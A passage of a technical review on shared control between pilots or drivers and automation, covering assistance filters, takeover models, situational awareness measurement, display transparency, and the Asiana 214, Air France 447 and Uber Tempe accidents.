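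Uzun and Yildiz proved that an aircraft that starts within the limits stays within them, provided that simple linear equations describe both aircraft and pilot. They then simulated an F-16 following a changing pitch angle. These are the changes in tracking error compared with the unaided model pilot:

| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
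| Slowly drifting | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter contained every fault, but it also removed more than half the benefit of working assistance. That could be a good trade if faults are dangerous and the assistance is only a convenience.

No real pilots took part, which matters more here than in most simulations because the protection depends on a model of how the pilot behaves. The computer has to know what pitch angle the pilot is trying to follow, and the equations assume a well-trained pilot who responds predictably. A pilot who is startled or has changed their mind may behave quite differently from the model, in which case the proof would no longer apply.

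### Switching on attention

Air-Guardian, which MIT researchers presented in 2023, uses attention to determine whether the pilot or the computer should fly. An eye tracker records where the pilot looks. A neural network flies the same route from camera images, and a saliency map shows which parts of each image most influence the network's output. According to MIT News, the pilot steers when both focus on the same thing, and the computer takes over when the pilot is distracted or misses something.

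AVweb's *MIT’s AI Copilot Improves Human Pilot Performance* reported that the copilot lowered flight risk and made navigation more successful in its first tests. The tests used a simulated aeroplane and a small quadrotor, and in some, a neural network trained to imitate pilots stood in for the human's attention. The results are early evidence that the mechanism works, but not that it would help a crew in a real cockpit.

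The central assumption is also doubtful, because a pilot may look somewhere else after seeing something the machine has missed, and the machine should not take over then. Matching gaze doesn't guarantee understanding either. The Georgia Tech analysts watched the control station and still failed to redirect the aircraft in time.

Later work has given gaze a smaller role. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) assessed eye tracking as part of a decision-support system for simulated drones, in which the operator still makes the choice. *SAFe-Copilot*, which shares an author, Daniela Rus, with the Air-Guardian paper, uses the driver's attention as only one clue to what the driver intends, which seems the better use of it.

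### Takeover as a cooperative game

A system could compare the cost of transferring control with the cost of leaving it where it is, instead of watching the pilot's eyes. Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, model this as a game in which human and machine each decide, at every step, whether to seek a change of control. The game is cooperative because both try to minimise the same total cost. Their *Flip-Team* (2026) develops the model further.

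When the human has control, it passes to the machine only if both agree. When the machine has control, the human can try to take it alone, which succeeds with probability p, or the two can agree on a handover, which always succeeds. Let D be the future cost saved by putting the human in control, h the human's cost of taking over, such as the effort of refocusing, and a the machine's cost of handing over. Trying alone costs h and saves pD on average, so it is better than doing nothing if

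D > h/p

An agreed handover costs an extra a but secures the remaining (1 − p)D, so it is better than trying alone if

D > a/(1 − p)

With h = 3, a = 2 and p = 0.7, these thresholds are about 4.3 and 6.7. The human should leave the machine in control if the saving is 4, take over alone if it is 5, and agree on a handover if it is 8.

The published rule uses the wrong threshold when p is low. If p is below h/(h + a), which is 0.6 in this example, trying alone is never the best choice, and an agreed handover is worthwhile only if D is greater than h + a, or 5. The theorem still uses a/(1 − p) because its proof omits the comparison between an agreed handover and doing nothing. The rule therefore favors a handover at p = 0.4 and D = 4, even though doing nothing would be better. The threshold is easy to correct, but the rule is optimal only after that correction.

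All the tests were simulations without real operators. In a lane-keeping task, *Flip-Team* reduced the worst-case cost by 18.65% compared with leaving the machine in control throughout, but by only about 1% compared with leaving the human in control. A companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), simulated a drone descending to a target height. Its switching method had a total cost of 40.5, against 43.2 for the human alone and 45.6 for the machine alone. A simpler rule, which gave the human control whenever the error was large, had a cost of 55.3. This was worse than never switching because the rule did not include the cost of each switch or the chance that the human would not take over.

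The models also make the human's part look easier than it is, because control switches within a tenth of a second in the simulations, whereas people usually need seconds to take over. *Flip-Team* defines p as the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the companion paper defines it as the likelihood that the human intervenes at all. The difference matters because an alarm might make a pilot more likely to intervene without making the attempt more likely to succeed.

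### Force feedback

In the designs above, a computer combines the inputs or chooses between them out of the operator's sight. Force feedback, also called haptic shared control, combines them at the stick or wheel. A motor pushes the control toward the machine's target position while the operator pushes it toward their own, and the vehicle follows the control's resulting position.

Suppose a car's motor pulls the steering wheel toward 10° right with a torque of 0.2 newton-metres for every degree the wheel is away from that angle. A driver who holds the wheel at 10° left has to resist 4 newton-metres, which at the rim of an ordinary wheel feels roughly like holding up two litres of water. If the driver's arms are as stiff as the motor, the wheel settles in the middle and the car goes straight.

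The standard failure of blending can therefore happen here too, with relative stiffness acting as α. But the driver feels the conflict at once and can change α by pushing harder or letting go. If designers cap the motor's torque, a driver who pushes hard enough will always overpower the motor.

Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012) tested shared control through force feedback in *Sharing Control With Haptics*, in which 42 people drove around curves in a simulator. Force feedback reduced the rate of steering reversals by 16%, the variation in steering angle by 15%, and the car's largest sideways error by 11%, compared with unaided driving. However, the automation alone reduced the largest error by 35%, so in these conditions it was more accurate without a human sharing control. The argument for keeping the driver involved rests on situations that the automation handles badly, which this experiment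 didn't include.

### Does blending hide who is in control?

Critics object that people whose inputs are blended with a machine's can't tell which movements are their own. Uzun and Yildiz cite an older form of this concern. In 1990, the design researcher Donald Norman argued that automation can compensate for a growing problem without giving the crew enough information about it. This happened on a China Airlines 747 in 1985, although its autopilot was not a blending system. After an engine lost power, the autopilot held the wings nearly level. The captain lost control after disconnecting it, and the plane rolled over.

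Blending adds a danger because it changes how the vehicle responds to the pilot. If α is 0.5, each movement of the stick has half its normal effect, and a pilot will learn to move it twice as far. If the machine then drops out, those larger movements take full effect. In the crossover model, a pilot with ω = 2 and a total delay of 0.3 seconds had a comfortable phase margin of 56°. Doubling the effect of every input raises ω to 4 and cuts the margin to about 21°, so the aircraft becomes much harder to hold steady until the pilot readjusts.

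Designers of force feedback reply that their method hides much less from the operator. The control's position is the command sent to the vehicle, and the operator feels the machine's contribution as a push. In *Haptic shared control* (2012), Abbink, Mulder and Boer argued that the human should always stay in control, continuously feel what the automation is doing, and be able to shift authority smoothly by changing how firmly they hold the control. This method requires a control that can push back. The springs in an Airbus sidestick can't convey what the autopilot is doing, so airliners with those sticks would need different ones.

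People can come to rely on a machine's help even when they can feel it. In *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?*, Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) had 32 people drive a simulator with several kinds of steering guidance, then switched the guidance off without warning. Drivers briefly steered worse afterwards if the guidance had been continuous, but not if it had acted only when the car strayed more than half a metre from the lane centre. Drivers kept to the centre less closely while this second kind was on, but both kinds prevented large errors. If sudden disconnection is the main worry, guidance that acts only on larger deviations seems safer, although it gives the driver less help the rest of the time.

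## Shared situational awareness

A pilot who works with an autonomous system needs to know what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. A push on the steering wheel lets a driver feel only the first of these.

Human-factors researchers call this kind of knowledge situational awareness. In 1988 Mica Endsley, one of the defenders of automation scales, divided it into three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. Suppose a pilot reads that a wingman has 600 kilograms of fuel left (level 1). The wingman burns 20 kilograms a minute and needs 25 minutes to fly home, so the pilot understands that the wingman has five minutes to spare (level 2). Its search needs another 12 minutes, so the pilot foresees that the wingman will have to leave before finishing (level 3). An error at one level carries into the next. If the fuel reading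 is four minutes old, the wingman has one minute to spare, not the five the pilot calculated.

### Who needs to know what

Individual awareness is what one person knows. For groups, the National Academies define team awareness as the degree to which each member knows what they need to know for their own job. They define shared awareness as the degree to which members have the same understanding of what more than one of them needs to know.

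A pilot and a wingman hunting for a ship need to share only a few pieces of information. Both need the same boundary around the missile battery, the same record of which areas of sea the wingman has searched, and the same plan for who flies at which height. They don't need to share the angle of the wingman's elevator or the pilot's radio conversation with a tanker. Sending everything to both would distract the pilot and gain nothing. But if they have different versions of the agreed heights, they could collide, however much other information each has. Before the Überlingen collision, the controller did not know that TCAS had ordered the Tupolev to climb.

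Even two human pilots can lose shared situational awareness when they sit apart. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes a NASA simulation in which ten airline crews handled diversions both side by side and from separate stations. When separated, the pilots became unsure who had control, who was entering a new altitude, and whether the other had finished a task. Pilots in a shared cockpit can settle such questions with a nod or a glance at each other's hands, but an autonomous co-pilot provides no equivalent cues unless its designers build them in.

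Shared awareness can also be wrong, since the definition requires only that the members agree.

### What awareness can mean for a machine

A machine can have situational awareness in a practical sense without being conscious. It needs a world model, which is a set of estimates of where things are and how they are moving, each with a margin of error. If an autonomous wingman last detected a ship a minute ago, and the ship was moving at 10 metres per second, the wingman should allow for the ship being anywhere within 600 metres of its last known position.

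An autonomous co-pilot also needs a model of what the pilot is doing, has probably noticed and probably wants. The National Academies add that it needs a model of its own limits, so that it can call for help in time. The automated pilot in the Georgia Tech experiment had no such model of its limits, so it flew into weapon rings without warning the analyst.

Shared situational awareness includes a record of what each side has told the other, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an autonomous wingman reverses its search to avoid a storm and sends the pilot a message. If the pilot then orders it to "continue to the last track", what the pilot means depends on whether they read the message. The wingman's computer therefore has to track whether each message has been sent, received, displayed and acknowledged. Even if the pilot presses a button to acknowledge a message, they may not have understood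 it. Air traffic controllers deal with this problem by having pilots read instructions back, so that the controller can hear a misunderstanding.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems that revise their own plans make such updating more important, because people and machines have to renew their agreement as the plan changes.

### Asking questions and asking for ratings

The most direct way to measure awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Experimenters freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask participants questions with known answers. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) used this method in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*. Their 31 participants spent 24 minutes on simplified cockpit tasks, including pumping fuel between tanks. The simulation stopped 12 times, and each time they answered 18 yes-or-no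 questions from a bank of 91. A level 1 question might ask whether a pump was on, a level 2 question whether a tank's fuel was rising, and a level 3 question whether the tank would fall below its limit within 30 seconds.

The average score was 4.87 out of 6 at each level, or 81%. Since a guess has a 50% chance of being right, someone who knew about 62% of the answers and guessed the rest would average the same score.

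Nobody can freeze a real flight, and the results depend on the choice of questions. Many researchers therefore use the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which people rate themselves afterwards. Three ratings cover the demands of the situation (D), four cover the supply of attention (S), and three cover understanding (U). The score is

SA = U − (D − S)

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) used SART in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. When participants watched a simulated self-driving car on screens, their average ratings on ten-point scales were 4.99 for understanding (U), 4.50 for supply (S) and 3.90 for demand (D). The totals are U = 3 × 4.99 = 15.0, S = 4 × 4.50 = 18.0 and D = 3 × 3.90 = 11.7, so the score, U − (D − S), is 15.0 − (11.7 − 18.0) = 21.3.

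SART does not compare any of its ten ratings with the facts. A pilot who wrongly thinks the automation is holding the aircraft's speed might find the flight easy and rate every understanding item 8, every supply item 6 and every demand item 2, for a score of 24 − (6 − 24) = 42. Then an alarm sounds and the pilot sees that the speed is dangerously low. If the pilot now rates every understanding item 4 and every demand item 9, with supply unchanged, the score drops to 12 − (27 − 24) = 9, even though the pilot understands the situation more accurately than before. Wang and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which SAGAT captured accurate knowledge, while SART was more closely related to confidence.

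In their experiment, eighteen people monitored a self-driving car or a drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. They used screens, a vest that vibrated on the side a hazard was coming from, or both. When they used only the vest, the screens were off.

| Information from | SART score, car | SART score, drone |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| Vest | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Both | 25.5 | 21.5 |

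Switching the screens off and relying on the vest raised people's ratings of their own awareness without a significant change in workload. Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the vest alone is enough for hazard awareness. Participants reported the number, positions and order of the hazards after each trial, but the published results are ratings, not the accuracy of those reports. Without screens, a person also cannot notice anything the vest was not programmed to signal. People rated their understanding significantly higher than with screens alone only when they had both the screens and the vest.

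The study is better evidence that the drone was harder to watch than the car. Demand and workload were higher with the drone and understanding was lower, although this may be partly because hazards could come from 14 positions around the drone and only eight around the car.

### Asiana flight 214

A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to inputs and events. Mode confusion occurs when the operator is wrong about which mode the automation is in or misunderstands what the current mode does. It is the central failure of shared awareness because the automation then responds to an action differently from how the operator expects.

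On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. An experienced captain who was still training on the 777 was flying. An instructor was monitoring him, and a relief first officer was watching from a seat behind them.

The 777's autothrottle moves the thrust levers with motors. Three of its modes were important that day:

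- **SPD** moves the levers to hold a chosen speed.
- **THR** sets the thrust needed to climb or descend.
- **HOLD** cuts power to the motors, so the levers stay where they are.

In HOLD, the autothrottle is still on but controls nothing.

Five nautical miles from the runway, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 was about 400 feet too high, and the trainee captain had to descend and slow down at the same time. The following sequence comes from the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), which Albright quotes at length in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*.

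| Seconds before impact | Events | Autothrottle | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | The trainee captain selects "flight level change". The aircraft begins to climb toward 3,000 feet, the altitude he had set in case they abandoned the landing. | Changes from SPD to THR and adds thrust | He expected less thrust and a faster descent |
| 81 to 77 | He disconnects the autopilot and pulls the levers back to idle | Changes to HOLD | He thought it would manage the speed again once he let go |
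| 35 | The aircraft passes 500 feet at its target speed of 137 knots, with the levers still at idle | HOLD | They expected it to maintain 137 knots |
| 27 | Speed falls below 132 knots, the reference speed for landing | HOLD | The same |
| 18 | At about 200 feet, the instructor sees a speed of about 120 knots | HOLD | He suspects that the autothrottle isn't working |
| 11 | A caution chime sounds at 114 knots | HOLD | |
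| 7 | The instructor pushes the levers forward, too late | HOLD, then THR | |

For about 70 seconds, neither the crew nor the autothrottle was adjusting the thrust.

The crew missed the change of mode. The trainee captain did not announce that he had selected flight level change, and the instructor was busy with the flaps. The word HOLD appeared in a green box for ten seconds, and none of the three pilots noticed it. Noticing it might not have been enough, because the trainee captain told investigators he thought the autothrottle would maintain the selected speed whenever it was on. When investigators asked another Asiana instructor what would happen after a pilot pulled the levers back, he predicted that they would move forward again by themselves.

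The autothrottle stayed in HOLD mode because the crew did not complete a routine procedure. Asiana crews usually switched off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turned the monitoring pilot's back on. The autothrottle would have returned to SPD mode if both had been off at the same time, but the flight data showed that the instructor's flight director stayed on throughout.

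The pilots shared a mistaken picture of the situation. *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, by the NTSB investigator Cox, reports that each of them had expected the autothrottle to engage and maintain the speed. Their agreement made the error harder to find, because nobody had a reason to question that expectation.

In *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the NTSB listed the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of the speed among the probable causes. It also found that the complexities of systems that were "inadequately described in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's pilot training" contributed to the crash. It asked the US regulator to require better training on the autothrottle's modes.

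Training can correct pilots' false belief that the autothrottle will always engage at low speed, but a design change could make it do so. The 777 already had a feature that would engage the autothrottle if the speed fell too low, but it did not work in HOLD. In Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*, Cox estimates that if it had, the feature would probably have added thrust 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the accident. The design change seems the stronger remedy, because it would also protect a tired crew that had forgotten its training.

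### Showing the plan, the reasons and the outcome

In this field, transparency means showing the operator what the machine is doing and why. In 2014, US Army researcher Jessie Chen and her colleagues proposed a model with three levels that resemble Endsley's. Level 1 shows the machine's goal and plan, level 2 adds its reasons, and level 3 adds the expected outcome, often with a measure of uncertainty. For a wingman, level 1 might be a line on the map turning away from the coast. Level 2 would mark the missile battery's new position, and level 3 would show that the search will finish four minutes late and that the battery's position is uncertain by 2 kilometres.

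Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the three levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent recommended a main and a backup plan for each mission. The main plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. As the display showed more, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, with no increase in workload or response time.

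A larger experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles in 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Showing students the reasons for the advice and the projected results made their choices more accurate and faster, and lowered their workload.

About half of the students also saw whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation, but this had no overall benefit. When the system was only "somewhat" confident, students rejected more of the bad advice, but they also rejected more of the good advice and took longer to decide. The label changed how readily they agreed but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. In an earlier study of flying in icing conditions, many pilots made it a rule to reject all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

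Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reviews three earlier experiments in which more transparency made people more likely to agree with the machine, and in one of them people became worse at rejecting its mistakes. Overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose 75 of 100 recommendations are right, and a more transparent display raises acceptance of the right ones from 80% to 96% and of the wrong ones from 40% to 52%. Correct decisions rise from 75 to 84, but the operator catches only 12 of the 25 errors, down from 15. That could be acceptable for choosing delivery routes but not for approving weapons.

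Other experiments found smaller effects or none. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) found no difference in awareness or workload between displays. Battiste and colleagues gave 12 airline pilots a diversion planner that showed how it had ranked the airports. The pilots preferred it to a version that didn't show this, but their ratings of awareness, workload and trust did not differ between the two.

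In a maritime study, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret an autonomous ship's collision-avoidance system. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on awareness and task performance but not on mental workload.

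The evidence is strongest for situations in which a person is asked to judge a recommendation. In both uncrewed-vehicle experiments, participants saw a plan on a screen and had to make a decision about it. By contrast, nothing on flight 214 prompted the crew to judge whether the autothrottle was doing its job.

### Showing more or showing less

The argument for showing pilots more information is that they need to see an autonomous wingman's plan to correct it. If the wingman displays its intended path, the pilot can object before it turns, but if it displays only its position, the pilot sees a mistake only after it has begun. The pilot also needs to see the reasons for the path, because a path that looks sensible may be based on an outdated position for a missile battery.

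One reason to show pilots less information is the time it takes to read. Suppose each of Chen's levels takes four seconds. A pilot with five wingmen then needs 20 seconds to read their plans, and a full minute to read their reasons and expected outcomes as well. If the displays change every minute, a pilot who reads everything has no time left to fly. The Air Force pilots who asked for less data as they gained experience may have reached the same conclusion.

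Getting a busy person to look is also difficult. The National Academies point out that transparency helps only when the operator is paying attention to the system, and that people are less likely to watch automation that is more reliable. The 777 did show its mode. Albright doubts that the label was easy to notice among everything else at the top of the display, and argues that a pilot with a hand on the thrust levers would have felt that they were at idle.

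A reasonable compromise is for the automation to always show its current plan, give reasons on request, and interrupt only when it stops doing something the pilot relies on. On flight 214, such a system would have warned the pilots as soon as the airspeed fell below its target with the autothrottle in HOLD, instead of 16 seconds after it fell below the reference speed for landing.

Designers can follow this rule only if they know what operators rely on, which may differ from what the manual describes. They can find out with little effort by asking operators. Rosenkrans (2015) reports in *Lasting Impact* that an Asiana ground instructor had warned students about the gap in the 777's speed protection and called it an "anomaly". According to Cox, the airline neither changed its manuals nor raised the matter with Boeing.

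### The machine's estimate of the pilot

A machine that could detect what its pilot had missed could display only that information. Smith and colleagues suggest that a display could add alerts when the pilot's perception is poor, combine information when understanding is poor, and add predictions when foresight is poor. To test whether a machine could detect these problems, they used six kinds of sensor to record participants' brain activity, blood oxygen in the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. They then tried to use these recordings to predict participants' scores on the freeze questions.

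Smith and colleagues' best model with all six sensors accounted for 41% of the variation in total awareness, and one that used only brain activity and eye movements accounted for 48%. The six-sensor model's average error was 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for models trained on scrambled scores. So the signals contain information about awareness, but they concede that it "may not yet be useful at an engineering level".

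A rough calculation supports that caution. Suppose a cockpit system with 41% accuracy in this sense issued alerts during the sixth of the flight when it estimated the pilot's awareness to be lowest. If the scores and estimates follow bell curves, only about half of its alerts would come during the sixth of the flight when the pilot's awareness was actually lowest, and it would miss about half of those moments.

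The model could perform worse with a new pilot, because each participant's data appeared in both the training and test sets. Each score was also an average over three successive trials, so test scores were partly based on the same answers as training scores.

In shared control, the machine's help changes the workload it is measuring, a further complication that Uzun and Yildiz identified. If the workload estimate falls after the machine takes over a task, the pilot may have recovered or may just have less to do.

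Intent is even harder to infer, because the same behaviour can serve opposite purposes. When the Asiana captain selected flight level change, the landing gear was down, the flaps were extending and the runway was ahead. A machine could have inferred from these facts that the crew meant to land and that a climb made no sense. But a crew that abandons a landing starts from the same configuration and does want to climb. Blocking the command could therefore have been dangerous, whereas a brief query, such as "Climb to 3,000?", would have been safe in both cases. Battiste and colleagues prefer this approach, in which human and machine discuss goals openly instead of relying on the machine to infer them.

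A pilot who doesn't answer a query may be unconscious. But incapacitation is so rare that even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose it happens on one flight in 100,000, and a detector catches every case but also raises a false alarm on one flight in 1,000. In 100,000 flights, there would be one true alarm and about 100 false ones. If the system then asks the pilot to press a button, and 99% of alert pilots do so in time, about one false alarm remains for each true one.

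The time allowed for a reply has to depend on the situation, since thirty seconds is reasonable in cruise but far too long just before landing. A button also can't detect every kind of incapacitation, because a pilot short of oxygen may be able to press it but be too confused to fly. The opposite error occurred over Colorado in 2025, when Garmin's Autoland radioed that a pilot was incapacitated although both pilots could fly.

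## Monitoring the machine and taking over from it

Most automation in service relies on its human far more than it checks on them. The machine flies or drives, and a person watches, ready to take over if it fails. The case against using people as a backup in this way runs as follows:

1. The machine sometimes fails, or reaches a limit, without warning.
2. Only the human can then recover.
3. People are bad at watching for rare events.
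4. People who have not been in control need time before they can act well.
5. That time is often missing.
6. So a human who watches and waits is an unreliable backup.

Machines can fail without warning. Battiste and colleagues give two reasons why automation ends up in situations it cannot handle. Either engineers knew about a situation but found no way to deal with it, so the manual tells the pilot to take control, or they did not foresee it. In both cases, the pilot has to deal with an unusual problem, often with little idea of how it arose.

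Decades of experiments support the claims about people, but the claim that only the human can recover is weaker because it often reflects a design decision.

### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on patrol aircraft missed submarines late in their watches. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a test in which a pointer jumped around a blank clock face once a second. Twelve times each half-hour, it jumped twice as far, and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers missed about 15% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

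Mackworth's volunteers had something to detect every two and a half minutes on average. Someone supervising a system that fails once in 10,000 hours has something to detect 240,000 times less often. But a real failure may be much easier to see than a double jump, so Mackworth's miss rates don't carry over directly to cockpits or cars.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used a task closer to real flying. Volunteers flew a simple simulation by hand while automation monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. People who only had to watch the engines caught nearly all of them. So people missed faults less because they were unable to watch than because they chose to attend to something else, which was fairly sensible given how rarely the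 automation failed.

Drivers can learn the same habit. Suppose a car's automation needs the driver to take over once in 1,000 hours, and its owner uses it for 300 hours a year and looks away for a fifth of that time. The automation will fail while the owner is looking away about once in 17 years, and until then the owner can conclude from every trip that looking away is safe.

Surveys and road studies are consistent with this. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a survey in which owners of partly automated cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things when the system was on, and thought it was safer to do them then. It also cites a comparison of two generations of one manufacturer's system. The later one steered for longer without interruption, and its drivers spent considerably more time on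 other tasks.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why improving the machine can make the human's job harder. Designers automate because they regard operators as unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators must also supervise the machine, and they have difficulty judging whether its decisions are right because it was installed to do the job better than they can.

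Skills also fade without use. Bainbridge noted that the operators of her day had learned to do their work by hand and relied on that experience, which their successors would lack. An airline pilot who flies 800 hours a year would meet a once-in-10,000-hours failure about every 12 years. The more reliable the machine, the longer that gap becomes, so the most successful automation may need the most operator training. Pritchett, who objects that pilots answer for machines they cannot properly oversee, also expects pilots who only monitor to lose their skills and fall behind on new technology, Brinkmann reports.

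### Takeover time and takeover quality

Takeover time is the time between a request to take over, or the event that makes a takeover necessary, and the moment the human first steers, brakes or presses a button. Takeover quality is how well the human then controls the vehicle. Researchers measure it, for example, by how close the car comes to an obstacle or how sharply the driver brakes or swerves.

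Researchers have studied take-over time far more because it is easier to compare. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean times it collected averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The shortest came from tasks like braking for a red stop sign, and the longest from experiments with a 60-second countdown or similarly relaxed conditions.

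Comparisons within the same experiment are better at isolating causes:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time (s) |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 |
| Driver holds a phone or other device | +1.33 |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 |
| Other traffic around* | +0.49 |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 |
| Request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 |
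| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request alone* | −1.41 |

*\*Based on five or fewer studies.*

Drivers take much longer to take over when they are holding a phone than when they are watching a film on a mounted screen, presumably because they have to put the phone down first. They also take longer when they have more time available, which they use to check mirrors or adjust their seats, so a long takeover time can be a good sign.

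The average of 2.72 seconds probably understates how long drivers would take on the road. Participants in most of the experiments took over more than once, whereas a real driver may go years before a first takeover. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a slow response can't injure anyone. The averages also excluded people who never responded.

Crashes also depend on the slowest drivers rather than the average one. Suppose individual takeover times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.4. About one takeover in 70 would then take more than seven seconds, and one in 600 more than ten, not counting drivers who have fallen asleep.

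Another analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, found across 51 studies that alerts cut takeover time by 64.7% and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, cut it by 14.8%. Zhang and colleagues also found that alerts helped, but by only 0.58 seconds, about a fifth of their average takeover time. The two analyses disagree about traffic. In the 51 studies, takeover time fell by 10.8% with each step up in traffic volume, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that traffic added half a second. Heavy traffic gives drivers more to check but also more reason to hurry, so the result may depend on which effect is stronger in a given experiment.

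A short takeover time can be misleading, because a driver who responds quickly may still respond badly. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering severely. They also describe two earlier reviews of the time available before the automation reaches its limit. According to one, anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver; according to the other, ten seconds is adequate. Drivers can have their hands on the wheel in under three seconds, so they presumably spend most of the remaining time working out what is happening.

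People can catch up if they have enough time and good displays. In a NASA experiment that Battiste and colleagues describe, 35 airline pilots at a ground station helped the pilot of a troubled aircraft divert. Some had been following the flight beforehand, while others received it with little more than a message that it needed help. Performance did not differ between the two arrangements. But planning a diversion is mission management, and the stabilising and guidance loops allow much less time.

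### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without consistent airspeed readings, so it disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual stall protection.

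The takeover was very fast by the standards of the driving studies. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigator, the co-pilot in the right-hand seat announced almost at once that he had the controls. But he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, and the captain returned after about a minute and a half, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

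The crew could have kept the aircraft flying by roughly holding its attitude and thrust, but neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. The stall warning was also confusing. Below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced it. When the co-pilot correctly but briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

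This accident shows clearly that pilots can take the controls without understanding the situation. It is poor evidence that they have too little time, because four minutes is a long time for a takeover. The outcome was also not typical. The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which Airbus airliners of the same family lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and all of them stayed within the flight envelope. Most crews can cope with this kind of handover, but a backup for an airliner has to work nearly every time.

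### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 69 kilometres per hour in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator at the wheel to step in if necessary. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead.

The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, to avoid braking for false alarms. The operator therefore got an audible alert only 0.2 seconds before the car struck and killed Herzberg.

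The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The car travelled about 108 metres in the 5.6 seconds after it detected Herzberg. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped within about 55 metres. On a dark road, a person might have spotted her later than the sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

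Uber's design had made the operator the only safeguard. The company disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. A few months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The NTSB blamed the operator's inattention first, and then Uber's poor supervision of its operators and failure to deal with their complacency. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

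### Hands-free driving and driver monitoring

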